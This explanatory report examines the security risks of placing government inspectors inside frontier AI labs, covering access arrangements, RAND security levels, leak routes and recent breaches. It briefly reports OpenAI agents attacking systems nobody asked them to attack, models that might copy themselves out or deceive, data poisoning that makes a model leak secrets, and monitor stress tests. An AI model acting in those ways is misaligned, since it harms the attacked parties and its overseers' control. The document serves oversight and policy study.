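# Security and confidentiality risks of placing government staff inside AI labs

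## What does it mean to place government staff inside an AI lab, and is anyone doing it?

An embedded inspector is a government employee who is stationed at a company, or has continuous access to it, to oversee its work. US regulators already oversee nuclear power plants and the largest banks this way. Several proposals would put embedded inspectors in AI labs, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable AI models. An inspector at a lab could see dangers that outsiders miss, but each inspector is also one more person who could leak the lab's secrets, sell them to a foreign intelligence service or lose them to a hacker.

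As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any government has placed staff inside an AI lab. Government scientists test some models before release under voluntary agreements. The closest arrangement is a small team from a private non-profit that has worked in Anthropic's offices since October.

### Four arrangements

"Letting inspectors in" can mean at least four things, and they expose very different amounts of a lab's information.

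The lightest arrangement is government testing before release. Agency staff test a finished or nearly finished model for hazards, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, without needing to enter the company's building. The White House drew up a voluntary scheme of this kind in summer 2026. In the blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), Alex Goryachev writes that companies may submit advanced models for testing up to 30 days before the public gets them. Officials went through the framework with leading developers in early August but would not publish it, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

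Visiting inspectors come to answer a particular question and leave after a fixed time. In *Send Them In*, the policy writer Anton Leicht complains that evaluators invited by developers to investigate an incident get six days and then have to explain in public everything they were not allowed to do. Those evaluators came from private organisations. Government officials could make the same kind of visit, but they would need the company's consent or a law allowing it.

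An embedded inspector stays at the organization being inspected. Michael Bennett's essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes the two main American precedents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors with offices at power plants. In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned each of the eight largest bank holding companies a team of 15 to 20 people who worked on no other firm.

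An embedded private evaluator has similar access but works for a non-government organisation. The best-known example is METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains how this differs from ordinary outside testing: embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the company's decisions about building and deploying it, and talk directly to employees. They lack the legal power that a statute could give a government inspector. They have access because the company agreed to it, and their main way to exert pressure is to publish.

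### Residence is only one part of supervision

The image of an official with a desk inside the lab is somewhat misleading, and Bennett's essay is mostly an attempt to correct it. He builds on the legal scholar Peter Wills's paper *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, which treats supervision as a distinct form of regulation that gives officials both information-gathering powers and wide discretion. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a shorter version of the argument, traces both elements to bank oversight, where supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees at any level, look at new products before launch and require changes when they have concerns.

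Bennett breaks the strong form of this into three parts:

- Wide information rights, with discretion over how to use them. Supervisors in finance and nuclear power can demand almost any document, sit in on internal meetings and question staff. Financial firms even have to keep work conversations on company email and phones, so that supervisors can read them later.
- Continuity. Large banks send in reports daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly, and supervisors spend most of their time reading them. Regular meetings and spot checks come on top, with an occasional deep examination of a single topic.
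- Long attention to one firm. A team that stays with the same company learns its technical set-up, its culture and its key people, and hears about problems informally before they reach an official report.

Physical residence is the most extreme form of that last item, and Bennett treats it as a practical matter. Nuclear inspectors are stationed at reactors because reactors are physical things. In finance, almost everything can be done remotely, and practice varies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, tends to post staff permanently at banks, while UK regulators tend not to. Bennett expects AI to resemble finance, except that he thinks "white-box" work, which examines a model's internals directly, should happen at the company's offices for security reasons.

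The secrecy risk of any proposal depends mainly on what the staff can access and where the copies go. Where the staff sit is secondary, and working on site sometimes carries less risk than working remotely. A supervisor who never visits but receives a daily feed of internal data may end up holding more of a lab's secrets than a resident who reads documents on the lab's own screens, and the remote supervisor's copies sit on a government network.

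Bennett also limits the model to industries where the stakes are high and the firms are few, because dedicated supervision is expensive. The United States has 54 nuclear plants and eight bank holding companies under the fullest supervision, and Bennett counts three to six US companies at the AI frontier. If each of those had a team the size of the Federal Reserve's, roughly 45 to 120 people would have deep access across the industry. That is few compared with the labs' own workforces, but each of them would be a worthwhile target for a foreign intelligence service.

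### Why people want inspectors

Labs currently concentrate their safety tests around the release of a new model, but Bennett's main argument is that the most serious risks will probably come earlier, while a company is developing its most advanced models and using them internally to do AI research. Before any pre-release test takes place, a model could undermine the safety training of its successors or copy itself out of the company's control, or somebody could steal it. Events in 2026 have made this less speculative. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), expressed alarm that AI systems now do much of the work of building the next generation, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. An agency that sees only the finished product would learn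 about either problem late. However, the argument only supports having somebody independent inside the company, and a private evaluator might be enough. It also leaves open what the inspector should measure, since AI has no agreed safety metric comparable to the nuclear industry's estimates of core damage. Bennett concedes this, and thinks it strengthens the case for giving supervisors discretion instead of relying on fixed rules.

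### What there is to lose

Four terms come up constantly in arguments about the security of these arrangements.

Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's permission or safeguards. Some developers publish their weights, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026. The leading American labs keep the weights of their best models secret.

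Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better or cheaper models. Some of this knowledge is in code and documents, and some is only in people's heads, so a person can take it out of the lab without copying a file.

Legally, a trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights and algorithmic secrets can qualify, as can ordinary business information such as customer lists and launch plans.

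Insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or damages what they can reach, deliberately or through carelessness. It applies to a lab's own engineers as much as to an inspector.

How much of this an inspector would access depends on the job. Bennett's list of what AI supervisors would want starts with the reasoning that models write out before answering, logs of their outputs, and versions of a model that will not refuse requests. As tools for examining models improve, the list extends to full access to a model's internals, and in some circumstances to training data. He leaves out training algorithms because they are commercially sensitive and unlikely to interest supervisors.

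That exclusion looks hard to keep. If the worst risks arise during development, someone has to check whether a training process is teaching a model to deceive or cheat, which is difficult without knowing how the process works. Amodei's proposal, unlike Bennett's, explicitly lets evaluators examine training pipelines. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing and training information as examples of the commercially sensitive material that prevents the company from publishing everything relevant to safety. The evaluators therefore need some of the information that the company most wants to protect.

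### The position in December 2026

The US government's technical capacity is mainly in the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. NIST's statement of its role, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, giving priority to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and with the intelligence agencies. The statement mentions no staff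 stationed at companies and no power to compel access.

CAISSI would also struggle to provide the inspectors. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its UK counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Split among 120 inspectors, that would be about $83,000 each, with nothing left for testing. The centre has no permanent leader either. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and NIST's head is filling in. According to the same report, the White House has asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, and CAISSI has stopped publishing its research. However, NIST is still issuing CAISSI's draft guidance, including a document on evaluation practices that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. A halt in the centre's public reports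 on how safely particular AI systems performed prompted questions from Congress in August.

The companies have moved faster. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. He cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported the access as permanent. Earlier evaluators had worked on what Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, calls a "limited, precarious and often remote basis". The new evaluators would get desks and access badges, and could publish their main findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, voiced support within hours. Altman also said OpenAI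 would welcome evaluators with employee-level access.

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, responded with conditions in a letter signed by dozens of people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the signatories asked for the same access to systems, data, tools and spaces as a company's internal assessors have, along with a line to the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. They also wanted each lab to take in several evaluators with different specialities. This is a large request from a security point of view, because it would give people from several outside organisations the same access as trusted staff.

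Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. That power is somewhat at odds with the September promise of no editorial control, though some right of redaction is probably unavoidable when the evaluators can see trade secrets. The consulting firm Accenture and the non-profit SecureBio are also working with the company as evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for this kind of evaluation, which for each would average at least twenty times CAISI's annual budget per year. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to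 see or how they should report it. OpenAI reached its own agreements in November. The same month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed making embedded evaluators one of five elements of federal legislation.

The White House has so far encouraged private oversight rather than placing government staff inside AI labs. On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

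The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the terms. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have an in-house team monitoring the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in force, and it will try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance.

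The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the audits. When the Associated Press reported in November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. An external auditor may also see much less than an embedded evaluator, since a firm can audit paperwork without watching a training run.

Leicht doubts that the government will stay out of the labs for long. He expects that after the next serious incident someone in the White House will want to send a person into the lab, and he worries that unprepared officials will overreact, for instance by reimposing export controls on models. If he is right, the first government inspectors could arrive before anyone has settled what they may see or who vets them.

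## What could leak through an inspector, and how?

OpenAI's November agreements with private evaluators are the best public guide to what an inspector would see. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI) lists four partners, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study how AI models behave or what goes on inside them. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the evaluators get checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with the researchers responsible, depending on the job.

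Even the pilot's access falls short of what Sam Altman offered in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. More access would help evaluators catch problems before a model is finished, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. A government inspector with legal powers could make the same argument and would be harder to refuse.

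### What a thief would want

Model weights are the obvious target. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that a thief who has them needs only the model's architecture, the structure its designers choose before training, and computers to run the model. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. They also avoid the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and nobody monitors how they use the stolen copy.

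An inspector seldom needs the weights. Most testing means sending a model questions and reading its answers, which a lab can allow without giving anyone a file to copy. White-box work is the main exception, and it would add to an already large group of people with access. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, many people have access to weights because so many teams help to build a model. The paper's first line of defence is to give access only to people who need it, for as long as they need it. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If the first group is right, authorising a whole team of 15 to 20 inspectors would be a serious step backwards.

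Permission to use a model is also valuable, and its misuse can cause harm even if no file leaves the lab. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats the models that labs run internally as high-value targets for theft and as tools that increase the damage a malicious insider can do. An inspector testing a version that never refuses a request has a capability the public lacks, and so does anyone who takes over the inspector's account.

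Algorithmic secrets may be worth more than any single model, because a better training method improves every model a thief trains afterwards. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

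The value of a stolen method depends on who has it. A recipe for a huge training run is of little direct use to someone without the chips, data and engineers, but they could sell it to someone who has them. Techniques for improving a model after its main training cost less to apply, and a small team could use them on a model whose weights are already public. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) reports that one such model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), and rates it close to the leading closed models. Knowing what does not work also counts as an insight, and an inspector who sits in on research meetings would hear a lot about that.

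An inspector could leak security flaws that the lab has not yet fixed. Someone who checks whether a lab would catch a misbehaving model will learn what the lab would miss. METR has already run a stress test of OpenAI's monitoring and has a preliminary agreement to run another. The results of such a test are in effect a list of what the monitors miss, which would be very useful to a spy inside the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the market price of an ordinary software flaw at between $10,000 and $2.5 million if the vendor does not yet know about it. Knowledge of a flaw stops being useful once the lab fixes it, so the danger depends on how long a report circulates before then.

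Evidence of dangerous capabilities is different because much of the harm from a leak would fall on the public. If inspectors find that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, their full record will include the questions that worked and the answers. A foreign intelligence service would learn from even a one-line summary which lab's model was most worth stealing. But a leak could also do the most good in this category, because if a company hid such a finding, the press might be the only way for anybody to learn of it.

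The last category is financially sensitive information. Google's parent company and Meta are publicly traded, and an inspector there could know about a failed training run, a delayed release or a serious incident before investors did. The inspector could also profit by trading other companies' shares, since a cancelled chip order could affect the supplier's share price and a strong unreleased model could affect competitors' prices. At a company preparing its first share sale, a damaging finding that leaked a week early could reduce the amount raised, even if the finding later turned out to be wrong.

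### Why weights and ideas need different defences

The weights of a model with two trillion parameters, which is smaller than Kimi K3, fill two terabytes at one byte per parameter. Copying them over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second takes about 44 hours. If the lab lets only one megabit a second out of the servers that hold the weights, the same copy takes about 185 days.

A training insight that someone can explain in 1,000 words takes up about 6,000 bytes as plain text, which a one-megabit-per-second connection can send in about a twentieth of a second. An inspector may not need a connection, since they can remember the insight.

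Labs already use the size of the weights as a defence. In 2025, Anthropic said that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and that two people must authorise access to the weights. A slow transfer gives the security team time to notice and stop it. A thief could halve the transfer time by storing each parameter in half a byte, with some loss of quality, or avoid the network by copying the weights to a portable drive. Bandwidth limits therefore only help a lab that also controls its hardware. A lab that does both can let an inspector question a model all day with little risk of the weights being stolen.

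Nothing similar protects ideas. RAND's 2024 study left architecture out of its scope partly because engineers can carry it out in their heads and many more people need to know it. The 2026 study found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. It gives the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The mechanism is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

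### RAND's security levels

RAND's two studies each set out five levels of protection. A system at each level should probably withstand a particular class of attacker, which RAND describes by roughly how many people, how much time and how much money the attacker can put into one operation.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of what the level adds for weights (2024) | Examples of what the level adds for insights (2026) |
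|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs | Intrusion detection on key devices |
| 2 | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Interfaces that resist copying, an insider threat programme | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, no personal devices |
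| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Hardware limits on the rate of output, isolated storage | Two-person access, travel rules, reporting of relationships |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | Cleared staff, no remote work, nobody in two top compartments |

The levels are cumulative, and the insight levels build on the weight levels. A lab can aim for a different level for each, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

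Level 3 matters most for inspectors because it is the first level designed to stop insiders. RAND called insider threats one of the biggest risks for a system at level 2. A lab below level 3 is poorly equipped to stop a dishonest inspector, but it is equally exposed to its own dishonest employees. In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

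The levels reflect expert judgement rather than measurement. The 32 people RAND interviewed for the weights study agreed on the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought level 3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

The 2026 study lists 44 ways to steal an insight, 38 of which come from the weights study. The six new ones explain why RAND's summary calls the attack surface (all the points where an attacker might get in) "human-centered". One is technical: poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets. The other five, none of which requires breaking into a computer, are former employees, drawing out information in conversation, watching or listening from outside a building, planting devices inside it, and reading over somebody's shoulder.

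The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted also rated human intelligence, meaning recruiting and manipulating people, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. There were only twenty experts, including three specialists in human intelligence and one AI researcher, and they rated what attackers could do without counts of past attacks. But regardless of the ratings, anyone who knows a secret short enough to share in conversation can give it away.

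### How the information could get out

A foreign intelligence service could place its own person in the inspectorate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar tactic against companies, in which an adversary spends years training someone to be a strong candidate for a sensitive job. They consider it expensive but very effective. A government agency hiring quickly for rare technical skills would be an attractive target.

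Recruiting a serving inspector is the more common method. Recruiters can offer money or appeal to ideology or resentment. Coercion often starts small: the target does a minor favour that seems harmless, then learns that it was a crime and that the recruiter will keep quiet only in return for another favour. Long-term romantic relationships are another old technique, and the small, sociable world of AI research has many opportunities to start them.

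Some inspectors would leak for their own reasons. One who thinks a lab is hiding a danger might tell a journalist, and one hoping for a job might pass information to a rival. An inspector who trades on inside information may not tell anyone, which makes this hard to detect by monitoring what leaves the lab's network.

Many leaks would be unintentional. More than 11 percent of reported US data breaches involved unintentional disclosure by the organisation itself, according to a figure RAND used in both studies. An inspector takes notes, saves drafts and emails colleagues, and each copy may be less well protected than the original. Even careful inspectors can reveal secrets in conversation, because a skilled questioner can make an interview feel like a chat between colleagues, and an inspector who is not an AI researcher may not know which details are secret.

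The lab's own AI tools are a newer risk, because coding assistants and research systems with broad access can show users material they have no permission to see. A government inspector would probably want to use internal AI tools, as METR's team at Anthropic does, and could then learn secrets the lab never meant to share.

An attacker who hijacks an inspector's account or device can reach whatever the inspector can. An inspector has at least two sets of accounts, one at the lab and one at the agency, and the lab's security team can defend only the lab accounts. Even a phone with no files on it is a risk, because an attacker who controls its microphone can listen to its owner's meetings.

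Finally, inspectors change jobs, and frontier labs want to hire people with the skills to inspect them. A former inspector who joins a lab could pass on a rival's methods without meaning to, because after a few years it is hard to remember where an idea came from. OpenAI's rules for its assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and a government scheme would need similar rules.

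### What is different about government staff

Most of these routes apply to a lab's own employees, who far outnumber any likely team of inspectors. Two things set an inspector apart.

The first is that inspectors report to people outside the lab. A lab can tell an employee never to discuss a project outside one room, but an inspector who obeyed that rule could not do the job. RAND's fifth level for insights forbids sharing an insight outside approved rooms and systems. Either the agency's offices and networks would have to meet the same standard as the lab's most secret areas, or inspectors would have to leave the insight out of their reports. A lab could not normally edit what an inspector tells a superior, but it has more say over what private evaluators report to outsiders. Apollo Research's agreement, for example, lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information from published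 reports.

Reporting lines can also grow, as with CAISSI's new informal line to the White House, which PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) also covered. An informal channel is harder to protect than an official one because there may be no rules on what can go through it or who keeps the records.

The second is comparable knowledge of several rival labs. Evaluators outside government can sometimes get this too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four competitors (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) each gave the evaluator access to their most capable internal models over the same month. But that was a voluntary pilot. An agency with inspectors at every lab would have this view permanently, and the labs might have no right to withdraw.

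Much of an agency's value comes from comparing labs, which lets officials notice when one has unusually weak monitoring. A foreign intelligence service that obtained those comparisons would learn which lab was ahead, in what, and which was easiest to steal from. Assigning each inspector to a single company, as in Bennett's model, limits what any one inspector knows, but the managers who compare the teams' findings would still see everything.

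An inspector can also leak one lab's methods to another by asking questions. Suppose an inspector has seen one lab run a particular check in the middle of training, and asks a second lab why it does not do the same. The question may be good for safety, but the second lab's engineers learn something about how a rival trains its models.

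## How well do AI labs keep their secrets now?

AI labs already lose secrets, and in the best-documented recent cases they lost them through people with authorized access. The public record probably understates the losses, because a competent spy who copies a document and stays in the job leaves little for a journalist or prosecutor to find.

### Known losses

In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology, according to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) in the newsletter Attack Surface AI. Workplace chat is a good place to look for algorithmic secrets because researchers discuss unfinished work there.

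Linwei Ding's theft is better documented because his case went to trial. Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He took thousands of pages of confidential information. Prosecutors said these included chip blueprints and other information about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models.

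In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Prosecutors said he had acted for the benefit of the People's Republic of China (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, each carrying a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States imposed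 sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This reflects badly on Google, because a trained thief could presumably have collected more than the thousands of pages this one did. However, the thefts began in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI research an obvious target, and Google has since had several years to tighten its controls.

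The closest parallel to placing an inspector in a lab is the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. In April 2026 Anthropic offered it to about 40 companies so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Members of a private Discord group reportedly gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) retells Bloomberg's account of how they did it. The group exploited the access of a member who worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and guessed the model's location using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training start-up.

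The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a California Cybersecurity Integration Center bulletin for public agencies, reports that three people were involved and that Anthropic said it had revoked their access.

In August Anthropic published its own account of what is probably the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took the weights or reached customer data.

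The defences around the weights therefore held, and the response was fast. Detection was weaker, since Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have got in, but that is a guess.

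Contractors far outnumber any likely team of inspectors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on rud.is, reports that roughly 50,000 people worked for Anthropic's human-feedback vendors between May 2025 and April 2026, and that only the vendors had vetted them. Most would have seen far less than an inspector, though, since their job was to interact with models and give feedback on the answers.

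AI labs sometimes leak their own secrets by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic revealed the existence of Mythos Preview early through a misconfigured content management system. Later that month it also exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

Lawsuits suggest that departing staff are another way secrets leak, but a complaint contains only one side's allegations. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking files before he accepted a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was trying to get xAI's trade secrets by hiring its staff. OpenAI denied any interest in other labs' secrets.

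### What the labs promise to stop

Anthropic has published a fairly detailed security standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. It put the standard into force in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

Anthropic aims to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its model weights. This includes attempts by criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not include attempts by states that specifically target Anthropic, or by about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

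The standard covers only some employees, and it sorts them by access:

- "Basic" insider risk comes from people who have no access, even temporary, to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic promises robust controls against them.
- "Sophisticated" insider risk comes from people who have that access permanently or can request it for a limited time. Despite the name, the definition has nothing to do with skill. The standard excludes these people, and it also excludes any insider whom a state has compromised.

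Until 14 May 2025, the exclusion explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened it the same month it put the standard into force.

Anthropic has controls aimed at people with access to its model weights. In October 2024 it described plans to give staff only temporary access to weights, make them justify each request, plant fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweep its offices for listening devices. The plans also included compartmentalizing training techniques, which matters because the security standard is about weights. By August 2026, rud.is reports, Anthropic was listing ten controls, including hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts, and had redacted caveats about six of them. It also acknowledged that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using new attack methods.

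Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For the industry, it recommends stronger security, roughly RAND's level 4, at developers whose models could replace scarce weapons specialists or dramatically speed up AI research. Level 4 should withstand most state-backed attacks. For models that could speed up AI research this much, Anthropic also recommends that developers limit the harm that insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, could do.

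Anthropic will not commit to these recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stop to build protections while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a reasonable worry about pausing, but a less convincing reason not to harden security, which a rich company can do while it keeps training models. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders. The same logs would presumably record an inspector's work on the company's systems.

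OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra security during development for any model that reaches, or seems likely to reach, its "Critical" capability level, even if the company never releases it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits OpenAI with accepting that principle but criticises the framework for leaving out most details of the extra security.

### The dispute over cloud providers

In late 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to withstand corporate espionage teams (Habryka 2025, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*). To serve customers, Anthropic places copies of its weights in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka argued that a senior executive at one of those companies could order a team to go to a machine holding the weights and copy them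 from its memory, which is hard to prevent when the attacker controls the building. Anthropic would therefore meet its standard only if it could stop its own cloud providers from stealing the weights, which he doubted.

He objected that the written policy promised more than Anthropic could deliver. He did not think placing the weights there was especially reckless, and he estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

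Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss particular partnerships. He later added that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, agreed. He read "insider" to include people at partner companies who have authorised access, citing the US cybersecurity agency's definition of insider threat. He doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from their partners, but said he would push for clearer wording.

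Habryka objected that everyone he had asked took "insider" to mean someone who works at Anthropic. The policy's wording probably supports him, since it lists "internal employees" among the attackers and never mentions data-centre staff as insiders. But Clinton's reply does not settle whether the protections would work against a cloud provider, and outsiders cannot check.

On Karnofsky's reading of the definition, a government inspector with authorised access is an insider. An inspector doing white-box work would probably need access to systems that process the weights, which would put them in the group that Anthropic does not promise to stop.

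Habryka and Karnofsky also disagreed about how many people are in that group. Habryka and the people he consulted had assumed 50 to 100, and he estimated that Karnofsky's reading would raise the number to between 2,000 and 3,000. Karnofsky did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, but he gave no figure of his own, and Anthropic's description of its security plans lists controls but gives no headcount. Both figures are therefore guesses, so it is unclear how much 20 inspectors would enlarge the group. They would add at least 20 percent to a group of 100 or fewer, but at most 1 percent to a group of 2,000 or more. Neither guess covers research code, which presumably more people can reach because engineers work on it every day.

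### An outside estimate

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from around May 2026, rates the security of frontier AI companies as broadly equivalent to RAND's level 3. It gives no scoring to support this estimate, which seems to rest on what the companies have published. It credits Anthropic with some progress towards level 4 because the company allows only approved programs to run and limits how fast data can leave its network, though it doesn't yet enforce that limit through hardware.

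Level 3 seems too high an estimate, because a lab at that level should be able to stop insiders, and Anthropic's standard doesn't cover the employees with the most useful access. The estimate also uses RAND's scale for the security of model weights, and a lab's algorithmic secrets may be less well protected.

### Foreign staff and export rules

US export law gives labs a separate reason to control what their own staff see. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country of nationality. The rule affects a large share of the workforce; by one estimate, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the US in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

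Such controls can be disruptive. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic cut off its foreign employees' access and, because it could not sort its users by nationality, suspended both models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation.

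Defence contractors and chip makers have long handled deemed exports through technology control plans, which are written procedures that set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in these plans: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security recommends a plan for every frontier lab with foreign staff who might see controlled information, but names no lab that has one.

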